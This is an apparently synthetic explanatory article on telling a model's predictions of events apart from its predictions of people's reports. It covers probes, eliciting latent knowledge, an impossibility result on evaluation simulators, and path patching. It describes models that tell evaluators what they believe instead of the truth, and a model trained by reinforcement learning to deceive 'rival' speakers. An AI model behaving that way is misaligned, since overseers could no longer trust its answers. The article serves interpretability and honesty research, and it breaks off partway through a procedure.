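# Does an internal variable affect a model's prediction of what people will report only through its prediction of events?

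## What does it mean for a model to predict an event and a person's report of it?

A predictive model takes in a description of a situation and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Neural networks now do this for many things at once, including physical events and what people say about them. The two predictions usually agree, because people mostly report what they saw, but they differ when someone misperceives the event. If a magician hides a coin in his sleeve while seeming to pass it to his left hand, a good model predicts that the coin is in the sleeve and that the audience will point to the left hand.

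That double task makes the inside of such a model hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher changes some quantity in the middle of the computation and finds that the predicted statement changes. The statement may have changed because the model now predicts a different event. Or the quantity may relate to the speaker, in which case the predicted statement would have changed whatever the events were.

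### The vault

Imagine a diamond on a pedestal in a locked vault. A camera films the pedestal, and a guard in another room watches the picture on a screen. Under the pedestal sits a scale whose reading goes to a log that the guard never sees. In the morning the owner asks the guard whether the diamond is still there. A model receives a record of the night (who came in, what they touched) and forecasts whether the diamond stays, what the camera shows, what the scale reads and what the guard will say. Four nights cover the cases:

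| Night | Diamond | Camera picture | Scale | Guard's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | in place | diamond | full weight | "yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | gone | empty pedestal | no weight | "no" |
| A thief puts a photograph over the lens, then takes it | gone | diamond | no weight | "yes" |
| A fault replays old footage of an empty pedestal | in place | empty pedestal | full weight | "no" |

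The guard's answer depends on the picture in every row, and the scale's reading depends on the diamond. On the first two nights, nobody could tell from the answers whether the guard was tracking the picture or the diamond.

W stands for the seen outcomes, the model's predictions of physical events that the person can perceive before reporting. Here, W is the predicted picture on the screen. U stands for the unseen outcomes, the model's predictions of physical events that the person cannot perceive before reporting. These include the scale's reading and the diamond's location, since the guard only sees a picture of the diamond. R is the predicted report. A convenient measure of R is the model's score for the answer "yes" minus its score for "no", so a positive R means the model predicts that the guard will say the diamond is there. Because all three are predictions, W will be the wrong picture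 if the model is wrong about the camera, and the predicted answer may still be a sensible response to that picture.

The fourth letter, Z, is the internal variable. A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers it produces on a given input are its activations. Z is some part of these activations that a researcher changes on purpose, from a base value z0 to a new value z1. It can be a direction in the space of activations, a subspace, or a set of individual activations. Changing Z is an intervention, which differs from observing the network because the researcher sets the value and later computations use it. For instance, Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, copied a small slice of activations from a run on a text about a red cup into a run on a text about a blue one,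 and the model's answer changed from blue to red.

A causal graph shows which quantities affect which. Each quantity is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if changing the first, with everything else fixed, changes the second. In the vault's graph, arrows run from the diamond to the scale, from the diamond to the picture, and from the picture to the guard's answer. An arrow also runs from anything done to the lens to the picture. No arrow runs directly from the diamond to the guard's answer. A neural network also has a causal graph, whose points are pieces of its computation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, describes the field's goal as extracting such graphs. But training produces the network's arrows, and they need not match the vault's. A network could easily contain a shortcut from something like "diamond gone"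 to "guard says no", since the two went together on nearly every night in its data.

### What a probe can and cannot tell

The easiest way to look for the model's internal representation of the diamond is with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for language models. Researchers run many labelled true and false statements through the model, record one layer's activations at the last token of each statement, and fit a classifier to predict the labels with as few errors as possible. If a flat boundary separates the two groups, the direction perpendicular to it is the candidate "truth direction".

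On statements about the classes of animals, such probes on the language model Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 1.0 (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one). When Bao and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the same probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. The probes therefore detect something that training put in the model, but this result doesn't show what it is.

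Suppose a researcher has records of 1,000 nights in the vault, and the camera worked properly on 990 of them. On those 990 nights, the diamond is there, the picture shows it, and the guard believes it is there. A variable in the model could stand for any of these three things. It is a world variable if it stands for the state of the world, an evidence variable if it stands for what the person perceives, and a belief variable if it stands for what the person believes. If the labels for all 1,000 nights are correct, a probe that tracks the guard's belief will be 99 percent accurate. If the labels come from people who watched the same screen as the guard, that probe will score 100 percent, and a probe that tracks whether the diamond is really there will score 99 percent.

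Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between two candidate labels "perfect aliasing", and built a game to show how misleading it can be. A prompt states a secret bit, and then a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model must give allies the bit and rivals its opposite. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so the fitting data can't be used to tell whether a probe fitted there tracks the truth or the answer. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to exactly 1.

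The numbers are stark. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, another language model, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. Probes fitted on ally trials and read at the last layer then scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. Taken at face value this says that the model has hidden or scrambled the truth. Yet probes fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. With Llama-3.1-8B under instructions to deceive, two probes that were both perfect on fresh ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials, so a good result where the labels agree gave no warning at all. (The game is a simple one. The prompt spells out the bit, so the successful probes may have read a retained copy of the input, and they also had about twice as many examples to learn from.)

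For the vault, the equivalent remedy is to include nights on which the picture is wrong, and to label them correctly. A person who sees only the screen cannot supply those labels.

There is decent evidence that facts and beliefs are separable inside a model. The models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) answer differently depending on whether the name Alice or Bob appears in the prompt. Probes trained on Alice's labels in Alice's contexts kept predicting her labels in Bob's contexts, even though the models' own answers there did not. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe for what people of an era believed is nearly at a right angle to a probe for truth. A network may well have several such directions, and it is hard to know which one a probe has picked up. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out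 that commonly held belief is one of the things that can be mistaken for truth, because the two correlate in the training data.

A second gap is that a probe detects a correlation, and the network may not use the information the probe finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers can train successful probes on activations with no causal connection to the output, and recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for interventions to confirm. A direction labelled "diamond present" might therefore contribute nothing to the predicted picture or to the guard's predicted answer.

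### Eliciting latent knowledge

The diamond comes from a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center. Their SmartVault has a camera and a great many actuators. A predictor takes the camera's first pictures and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure then looks for actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions will protect the diamond. Others may swap it for a fake or interfere with the camera, and the forecast video looks equally good. (The guard and the scale are additions to their story.)

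If a predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on the screen because a robber is about to cover the lens, it must represent the robber's trick somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting that information out as honest answers. The obvious approach is to add a second output, a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on easy nights, when they are sure of the answers, and hope it generalises to hard ones.

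Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training cannot distinguish. They suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a causal graph with probabilities attached. The two nets may have quite different nodes. The human's might have a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have a node for every position in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches the predictor's nodes for the diamond and reports which of the human's categories its position falls under. The human simulator works out what a human would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone, and gives that as its answer.

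On the night of the photograph, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". On easy nights they give the same answers, so they have the same training loss. If the labelers ever make a mistake, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

A human simulator's "yes" correctly predicts the guard's answer, and a good model ought to make that prediction. The "yes" is false only when someone takes it as an answer about the diamond. A model that predicts both events and reports therefore needs something like a human simulator inside it, and anyone searching the model for its prediction about the diamond may find the simulator instead.

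Much of the 2021 report considers richer training data and penalties on the reporter, including one for reading activations too far "downstream", close to the finished video, and finds a weakness in each. The report concludes fairly firmly that using information beyond behaviour seems necessary, since many reporters achieve a good loss and some of them behave badly elsewhere.

### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

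Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned that judgement into a theorem. They use a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with separate kinds of points for chance events, decisions and rewards. The developers observe some of the variables, and the reward they give in training cannot depend directly on the others, which are latent. An agent is a rule that supplies a policy for every way the environment's probabilities might shift, and a robustly capable agent supplies the best policy each time. An honest answer gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own causal model and observations. It can still be wrong, as when a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time and repeats one of their rare bad calls.

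An evaluator, human or otherwise, rewards each answer that matches its own best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an "evaluation simulator", a slightly broader term than "human simulator".

The theorem assumes that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, so the agent has a variable for the diamond. This excludes the mismatch between two Bayes nets that worried Christiano and colleagues most. The theorem also assumes that the agent makes no errors about what it directly observes, and that the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on at least one other distribution. Finally, it assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might output any agent that performs optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the strategy may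 output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two reward rules. The first rewards the best guess about the truth, and the second rewards agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, both rules reward the same answers there, so an agent that is perfect by the second rule is also perfect by the first. On a distribution where the evaluator makes mistakes, the rules reward different answers, and an agent that follows the second rule gives the evaluator's mistaken guess. This agent loses no reward in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it.

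The theorem shows that the bad outcome may occur, but doesn't give its probability. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between solutions. Real training procedures favour some solutions over others, and could turn out to favour honest ones, but the theorem doesn't cover a strategy known to favour honest solutions. Developers still can't tell from perfect answers throughout training which agent they have, because both agents would give those answers.

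Friedl and colleagues prove a harsher result for cases where the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the agent can learn. Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. This result holds for almost all environments in which the best policy varies with the circumstances and the answer affects only the reward. A SmartVault that chose its actions based on the reporter's answers during training would not meet the second condition.

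Looking inside the model makes sense because two agents that answer differently on some night must differ somewhere in their computation, even if they agree on every night in the training data, and that difference would be in their activations. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from studying a model's internals only as future work, and say they offer no solution. The upside-down probes on Gemma also examined a model's internals, and on their own they didn't settle the question.

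### Only through the picture?

Intervening on an internal variable can tell us more than probing it, because an intervention tests what the variable does. We want to know whether changing the variable Z from z0 to z1 changes R, the model's prediction of the report, only by changing W, its prediction of the event.

Suppose that Z is the direction that a probe has labelled "diamond present". On a quiet night, the predicted picture shows the diamond and the guard's predicted answer is "yes". The researcher sets Z to the value it has on nights when the diamond is gone, and the predicted picture now shows an empty pedestal and the predicted answer is "no". This result is consistent with Z standing for the diamond, but also with Z affecting the two predictions separately. The researcher then makes the same change to Z while holding the predicted picture fixed, with the diamond in full view. If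 the predicted answer returns to "yes", Z affected the answer only through the picture. If it stays at "no", Z has a separate route, which means any influence on R that does not pass through W. Part of the change may also remain, and dividing the effect between the two routes requires exact definitions of a direct and an indirect effect.

A real guard looking at a picture of the diamond says "yes" whether or not the diamond is there, so the vault has no separate route from the diamond's presence to the guard's answer. If the model has a separate route from "diamond present" to the answer, that suggests the model has learned a shortcut or the probe's label is wrong. This inference depends on W containing everything the guard could go by. If the guard can also hear glass breaking through the wall, W should include the sound as well as the picture. A researcher who leaves the sound out will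 mistake its effect on the guard's answer for a separate route.

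## How is an effect divided between a direct and an indirect route?

Epidemiologists have long faced this problem. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them also affects the disease. A doctor who sees more recoveries among treated patients may want to know how much of the improvement comes from the drug itself and how much from the extra aspirin. Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992) laid the foundations of the modern answer. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the source of the aspirin example, extended it to causal graphs with any kind of equations. In the vault, the internal variable Z corresponds to the drug, the predicted picture W to the aspirin, and the predicted answer R to recovery.

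### Four combinations

R(z, w) is the report that the model predicts when a researcher sets Z to z and holds the predicted picture at w. W(z) is the picture that the model predicts when the researcher sets Z to z and changes nothing else. Substituting W(z0) for w gives R(z1, W(z0)), the report that the model predicts when Z has its changed value, z1, but the picture is held at the one predicted under the base value, z0. Statisticians call this a nested counterfactual because it has one "what if" inside another.

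An invented model will make the arithmetic easy. Z is 1 for "diamond present" and 0 for "diamond gone". W is 1 if the predicted picture shows the diamond and 0 if it shows an empty pedestal. The model follows two equations:

W(z) = z

R = −2 + 3W + 0.5Z + ZW

The base case is the theft in plain view, so z0 = 0 and z1 = 1.

| Z | Picture | Quantity | Value of R | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
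| gone | empty pedestal | R(z0, W(z0)) | −2 | "no" |
| present | empty pedestal | R(z1, W(z0)) | −1.5 | "no" |
| gone | diamond | R(z0, W(z1)) | 1 | "yes" |
| present | diamond | R(z1, W(z1)) | 2.5 | "yes" |

These are the same combinations of diamond and picture as on the four nights in the vault, and the favoured answer matches the guard's every time. Z has some influence of its own on the scores, even though the favoured answer depends only on the picture. Changing Z raises R by 0.5 with an empty pedestal on the screen and by 1.5 with the diamond on the screen.

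A researcher can get R(z0, W(z0)) and R(z1, W(z1)) by setting Z and running the model, assuming that holding the picture at the value it would have taken anyway makes no difference. The other two quantities combine the Z of one run with the picture of another, which is hard to do in medicine. To observe how a patient fares with the drug and the aspirin he would have taken without it, a researcher must first find out what he takes without the drug. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate the two routes without special assumptions. Neural networks are easier to study this way because a researcher can run the same input through the same weights repeatedly and record every intermediate value.

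### The definitions

The total effect is the change in R when Z changes and everything downstream responds:

Total effect = R(z1, W(z1)) − R(z0, W(z0)) = 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5

The pure direct effect is the change in R when Z changes and the picture stays at its base value:

Pure direct effect = R(z1, W(z0)) − R(z0, W(z0)) = −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5

Pearl compares the direct effect with an American court's test for discrimination at work. The court considers whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of another race or sex and nothing else had differed. An employee's sex may also affect the decision indirectly, through their qualifications, but the test excludes that effect.

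The pure indirect effect leaves Z at its base value and gives the picture the value it would take if Z changed:

Pure indirect effect = R(z0, W(z1)) − R(z0, W(z0)) = 1 − (−2) = 3

In the medical case, this means withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as he would have taken with it.

The pure effects come to 3.5, which is 1 less than the total. The difference comes from the ZW term, which adds a point to R only when Z and W are both 1. Neither pure effect includes that combination. The interaction is the part of the total effect that appears only when Z and W change together:

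Interaction = R(z1, W(z1)) − R(z1, W(z0)) − R(z0, W(z1)) + R(z0, W(z0)) = 2.5 + 1.5 − 1 − 2 = 1

To prove that the three parts always make up the total, call the four values in the table a, b, c and d, from top to bottom. The pure direct effect is b − a, the pure indirect effect is c − a, and the interaction is d − b − c + a. Their sum is

(b − a) + (c − a) + (d − b − c + a) = d − a,

which is the total effect. The proof uses nothing but subtraction, so it holds for any network, however nonlinear. The same is true of averages over many inputs.

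The interaction, defined as what is left over, can also be written as (d − c) − (b − a), which is the direct effect with the changed picture minus the direct effect with the base picture. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* likewise describes the interaction as the change in the direct effect when the mediator (the variable in the middle, here W) goes from one value to the other. An interaction of zero therefore means that changing Z adds the same amount to R whichever of the two pictures is on the screen.

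The invented equations are less special than they look. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, write the outcome as

β0 + β1a + β2a′ + β3aa′,

where a is the setting that acts directly and a′ is the setting that determines the mediator. If both settings are either 0 or 1, this formula fits any four numbers exactly. β1 is then the pure direct effect, β2 the pure indirect effect and β3 the interaction. In the vault they are 0.5, 3 and 1, and a researcher with four scores from a real network could find them in the same way.

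In some cases, the whole effect comes from interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Patients who take the drug get better, but the pure direct effect is zero because the drug doesn't work without the activated proteins, and the pure indirect effect is also zero because the activated proteins don't work without the drug.

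### What share goes through the picture?

A researcher who wants to report one percentage has to count the interaction as part of either the indirect or the direct effect. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, showed that what people often take for the indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus an interactive part. That sum, the total indirect effect, is R(z1, W(z1)) − R(z1, W(z0)). Adding the interaction to the pure direct effect instead gives the total direct effect, R(z1, W(z1)) − R(z0, W(z1)).

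| Interaction counted as | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Share through events |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 1.5 (total) | 3 (pure) | 67% |
| indirect | 0.5 (pure) | 4 (total) | 89% |

It seems fair to call the extra point indirect, since it appears only because Z changes the picture. But it also seems fair to call it direct, since changing the picture moves the answer by only 3 points unless Z also affects the answer by another route.

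Counting the interaction as indirect is risky when the question is whether Z acts *only* through the picture. Without the 0.5Z term, the invented model becomes R = −2 + 3W + ZW. The pure direct effect is then zero, and the total effect and total indirect effect are both 4, so the share through events is 100 percent. Yet with the diamond on the screen, changing Z still moves the predicted answer by one point. Z therefore has a separate route to the answer, which has no effect while the pedestal looks empty. To rule out such a route for this change in Z, a researcher needs both the pure and the total direct effect to be zero, which means testing the change once with each picture held fixed.

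The starting point matters for the same reason. Suppose two researchers use the same model and both count the interaction as indirect, but the first starts from the theft and adds the diamond, while the second starts from a quiet night and removes it. Going from 0 to 1, the pure direct effect is 0.5 out of 4.5, so the first researcher reports that 89 percent of the effect goes through the picture. Going from 1 to 0, the total effect is −4.5 and the pure direct effect is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the second reports 67 percent.

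According to Pearl's 2001 paper, the total effect of a change equals its pure direct effect minus the pure indirect effect of the reverse change. In the vault, the pure direct effect is 0.5 and the reverse change has a pure indirect effect of −1.5 − 2.5 = −4, so the total effect is 0.5 − (−4) = 4.5. Without an interaction, reversing the change only flips the sign of each effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

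Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, regard this dependence on direction as a paradox. In their example, cigarettes affect heart disease partly through blood pressure. If heart disease depends only on the interaction between smoking and blood pressure, the usual method implies that all the harm from smoking more comes through blood pressure, but none of the benefit from smoking less does. They also find that the split for a large change may be inconsistent with the splits for the smaller changes that make it up.

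Their remedy is to move the treatment from its old value to its new one in infinitely small steps, divide the effect of each step into direct and indirect, and add up the results. The interaction is negligible in a small enough step. In the invented model, moving Z from 0 to 1 this way gives a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 3.5, or 78 percent of the total. The method splits the interaction equally between the direct and indirect effects, and reversing the change no longer alters the percentages. A direction in a network's activations has intermediate values, but the network may never produce an activation halfway between "gone" and "present" in ordinary use, and its response to one may be of little interest.

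The percentages also depend on how the researcher measures the report. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only answers, and R is the difference between their scores, which the network converts into probabilities in the usual way. The four values in the table correspond to "yes" probabilities of about 12, 18, 73 and 92 percent. Measured in probabilities, the share through events is 76 percent if the interaction counts as direct and 92 percent if it counts as indirect. The same model gives different percentages because equal steps in the score are not equal steps in probability, which changes the interaction's fraction of the total effect.

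Percentages are least helpful when the two routes work in opposite directions. Pearl cites the case of a birth-control pill that researchers suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also lowers the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. If the term 0.5Z in the vault were −3.5Z, the total effect would be 0.5, and the pure indirect effect of 3 would be 600 percent of it. It is better to report the separate effects in points.

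### One name for two quantities

The terms "pure" and "total" come from Robins and Greenland. Pearl prefers "natural" because the mediator keeps the value it would naturally have had, rather than one an experimenter sets. His natural direct and indirect effects are the same as the pure direct and indirect effects. The pure indirect effect is 3 in the vault.

Many later writers kept the meaning of "natural direct effect" but changed the meaning of "natural indirect effect". Steen and Vansteelandt define the natural indirect effect as the outcome under treatment minus the outcome under treatment with the mediator at its untreated value. This is the total indirect effect, which is 4 in the vault example. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) uses the same definition, whereas Kawakami and Tian follow Pearl. The table of decompositions in the statistics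 package SAS divides the total effect into "natural direct" and "natural indirect" effects and includes the interaction in the indirect effect.

| Quantity | Value | Pearl's name | Steen and Vansteelandt's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(z1, W(z0)) − R(z0, W(z0)) | 0.5 | natural direct | natural direct |
| R(z0, W(z1)) − R(z0, W(z0)) | 3 | natural indirect | pure indirect |
| R(z1, W(z1)) − R(z1, W(z0)) | 4 | (minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change) | natural indirect |

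The later usage is convenient because its natural direct and indirect effects always add up to the total, whereas Pearl's do so only if the interaction is zero. Two papers could therefore report "natural indirect effects" of 3 and 4 for the same model and both be correct. To compare them, a reader has to check each formula for the value Z has while the picture changes.

### Holding the picture at a chosen value

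There is a simpler way to look for a separate route. The researcher picks a picture w, holds the prediction there, and changes Z:

Controlled direct effect at w = R(z1, w) − R(z0, w)

This quantity has no nested counterfactual, because the researcher chooses w herself and doesn't need to know which picture the model would have predicted under some other value of Z. This is a great advantage in medicine, because an experimenter can assign the drug and the aspirin dose at random and compare groups of patients.

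In the invented model, the controlled direct effect is 0.5 + w, so it is 0.5 with an empty pedestal and 1.5 with the diamond. It depends on the picture whenever there is an interaction. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he takes a certain drug, which helps him only if he also takes aspirin. The drug's controlled direct effect on him is zero without aspirin but not with it. Finding no controlled direct effect at one chosen value of the mediator is therefore not enough to show that there is no separate route.

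On a single night, the pure direct effect is the controlled direct effect at W(z0), the picture from the base run. The two differ when a researcher averages over nights with different base pictures. Suppose that the invented model behaves as above on 80 of 100 nights, and that on the other 20 it predicts a photograph over the lens, so the picture shows the diamond whatever the value of Z. The pure direct effect is 0.5 on the 80 nights and 1.5 on the other 20, which averages to 0.7. A controlled direct effect would use the same picture on all 100 nights, so it would be 0.5 or 1.5, depending on the picture. Pearl's formula for simple models likewise gives the pure direct effect as an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each mediator value occurs in the base condition.

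Controlled direct effects are enough to tell whether Z has a separate route. If the effect is zero with the picture held at W(z0) and at W(z1), the pure direct effect and the interaction are both zero, so the total effect equals the pure indirect effect. If the effect is nonzero with any picture, Z has a separate route, at least while that picture is on the screen. To rule out the route more generally, a researcher can repeat the test with other pictures, including ones that neither run produced.

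Controlled direct effects don't measure how much of the effect goes through the picture, because subtracting one from the total effect can leave a remainder that isn't indirect. On one of the photograph nights, for example, changing Z doesn't change the picture, so none of the effect can go through it. The total effect is 1.5, and the controlled direct effect with the picture held at an empty pedestal is 0.5. The remainder of 1 is all interaction.

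She also cannot measure a "controlled indirect effect" separately. That would require blocking the direct arrow from Z to R, but there is no variable on that arrow to hold fixed. Holding the picture fixed blocks only the route through the picture. This is why Pearl calls the idea of an indirect effect incomplete without the nested definition. His solution is to switch off an arrow instead of holding a variable fixed.

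### Choosing the arrows

The same idea works for any number of routes. If the guard can also hear the vault, W has two parts, the picture P and the sound S. S is 1 for silence and 0 for breaking glass. A researcher may want to know how much of Z's effect on the answer goes through the picture alone.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, study effects that pass along some arrows of a graph and not others, building on a definition from Pearl's 2001 paper. It works as follows:

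1. Run the model with Z at z0 and record every value.
2. Choose the arrows that make up the route of interest.
3. Work through the graph again from Z to R. Each chosen arrow carries whatever value its source has after the change, starting with z1 at Z itself. Every other arrow carries the value that its source had in the base run.
4. Subtract the base value of R from the new one.

The difference is the path-specific effect. It is the pure direct effect if the researcher chooses only the arrow from Z to R, the pure indirect effect if they choose only the arrows from Z to W and from W to R, and the total effect if they choose every arrow. Nabi and colleagues use an equivalent definition to train models for decisions such as hiring, so that race or sex has little or no influence along routes that people consider unfair.

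To get numbers for the vault, let P(z) = S(z) = z, and let

R = −2 + 2P + S + 0.5Z + ZP.

The total effect is still 4.5. For the route through the picture, P receives z1, while the answer receives the new picture, the old sound and the old Z. R rises from −2 to 0, so this route has an effect of 2. The route through the sound has an effect of 1, and the direct route still has an effect of 0.5. These add up to 3.5, which is 1 less than the total because they again leave out the interaction between Z and the picture.

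With several mediators, each effect also has more versions. The picture adds 2 points if Z is at its base value for the direct route, but 3 points if Z is at its changed value there. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* sets out the versions for two mediators and finds a combination that adds up to the total effect. It also warns against the practice in earlier work of measuring each route with everything off that route kept at its base value, then expressing each result as a share of their sum. In the vault, this would give the picture a share of 57 percent, although its 2 points are only 44 percent of the total effect.

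Routes can also run through several mediators in a row. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops on looking for work and sent another 552 a booklet of tips. The workshops might improve people's mental health by helping them find jobs. They might also raise people's confidence, which could improve mental health directly or make it easier to find a job. To isolate the route through jobs but not through confidence, one first asks which jobs people would find if they attended the workshops but had only the confidence that goes with the booklet. The next question is how they would feel with those jobs if everything else were as the booklet left it. In symbols, with 1 for the workshops, 0 for the booklet, L for confidence, M for employment and Y for mental health, the nested counterfactual is

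Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))).

Subtracting Y(0), the outcome with the booklet alone, gives the path-specific effect.

The effect of the workshops on mental health through confidence and then employment is harder to isolate. Confidence would have to take its changed value when it affects employment and its base value when it directly affects mental health. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness, and Pearl notes that ordinary data cannot determine this kind of effect even when the graph has no hidden common causes.

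## How are the two routes measured inside a neural network?

A neural network is a calculation, so a researcher can copy any intermediate number and use a different value in each later step that uses it, whereas a doctor cannot give one patient two levels of confidence at the same time. To measure the two routes, the researcher has to decide which numbers to copy and where to put them.

### The parts of a transformer

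Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers that the model's layers then revise. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has 12 layers and uses a list of 768 numbers for each token.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP works on each token separately. It expands the token's list to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. Heads and MLPs add their output to the list instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final token into a score for every possible next token.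 If the prompt ends by asking what the guard will say, the researcher reads R from the scores for "yes" and "no".

Because the parts only add to the stream, information that enters early remains available to every later layer unless something cancels it. Suppose a direction in layer 5 represents the diamond, heads in layers 7 and 8 work out the picture, and heads in layer 10 produce the answer. The heads in layer 10 receive both the picture and the layer 5 direction through the stream. A transformer therefore always has a channel that bypasses the picture, and the experiment has to test whether the model uses it.

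### From activations to paths

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with the corresponding activation from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the output of one attention head. She then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that head's output with the saved one. If the model now predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome", the head matters for recalling where a landmark is.

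*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes an early application of causal mediation analysis to transformers, by Vig and colleagues in 2020. Replacing "nurse" with "man" in the prompt "The nurse said that" changes the likely next word from "she" to "he". Vig and colleagues intervened on individual neurons and attention heads, but did not consider the paths between them.

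A patch on Z changes it for every part that receives it, so the patch gives the total effect. Path patching replaces an activation only as it arrives along chosen connections. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain their general version with a network of two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to the stream. For an input x, the network computes

x + f0(x) + f1(x + f0(x)).

The input appears four times, once for each path it can take to the output. With a number on each appearance, the formula becomes

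x0 + f0(x1) + f1(x2 + f0(x3)),

and the researcher can put a different value in each place. Suppose that x is Z, f0 computes the picture and f1 helps to compute the answer. If Z affects the answer only through the picture, then changing x0 and x2 makes no difference. To test this, she sets x0 and x2 to z1, leaves x1 and x3 at z0, and sees whether the output moves. The result is R(z1, W(z0)), the nested counterfactual in the pure direct effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out the same correspondence in general: path patching computes a version of Pearl's path-specific effect without the probabilities.

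She could also change x3 but not x1. The output of f0 would then have two values at once, one going to f1 and the other to the final sum. So in a network, a recanting witness can take both of the required values.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried the method on a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Such models predict "athan" after the text "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer records which token came before each token, and a head in the second layer finds the token that followed the earlier "N" and copies it. The researchers listed the paths that this explanation requires, replaced the inputs to the second-layer heads along every other path with inputs from an unrelated text, and measured how much the model's loss changed on 100,000 passages. On their scale, 0 percent means that a list of paths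 does no better than ignoring the second-layer heads, and 100 percent means that the loss is unchanged on every example.

The standard explanation scored 28.2 percent. Adding paths on which first-layer heads pass on information about the current token raised the score to 48.6 percent, and extending the match from the last token to the last three raised it to 55.2 percent. The researchers then noticed that one of the heads also made any earlier token more likely to recur, whatever came before it. Adding paths for this behavior raised the score to 73.5 percent. The standard explanation had sounded complete but missed most of the effect, and a researcher's first list of the activations that carry the picture could easily be as incomplete.

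### A procedure for the vault

No published experiment seems to have done all of the following steps for predicted events and predicted reports. The procedure combines published methods and uses the vault as the example.

1. **Pair the nights.** Choose a base night, such as the theft in plain view, and a source night that differs from it as little as possible apart from the diamond.
2. **Find Z.** Fit a probe on nights that include some with a wrong picture, and choose a direction in a layer before the model predicts the picture. Record its value on the source night as z1. Patch z1 into the base run and check that the predicted picture changes.
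3. **Find the activations that carry W.** Ask the model what the screen will show, and look for later heads, MLPs or directions that change its answer when patched. Check that they also matter when the model predicts the guard's answer. They must not include the whole residual stream at any layer, because the stream also carries Z, and freezing all of it would block the separate route too.
4. **Record two runs.** Run the base night once without changes and once with Z set to z1. Save the activations for W from both runs.
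5. **Freeze and replace W.** Run the base night with Z at z1 and the picture's activations from the unchanged run. Then run it with Z at z0 and the picture's activations from the run with z1.
6. **Read R** in all four runs, and check that the predicted picture is the intended one each time.
7. **Average** each difference over many pairs of nights.
8. **Repeat with controls**, using random directions and directions for unrelated facts, such as the colour of the thief's coat.

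| Run | Z | Picture's activations | Quantity | Value in the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | z0 | the run's own | R(z0, W(z0)) | −2 |
| Changed | z1 | the run's own | R(z1, W(z1)) | 2.5 |
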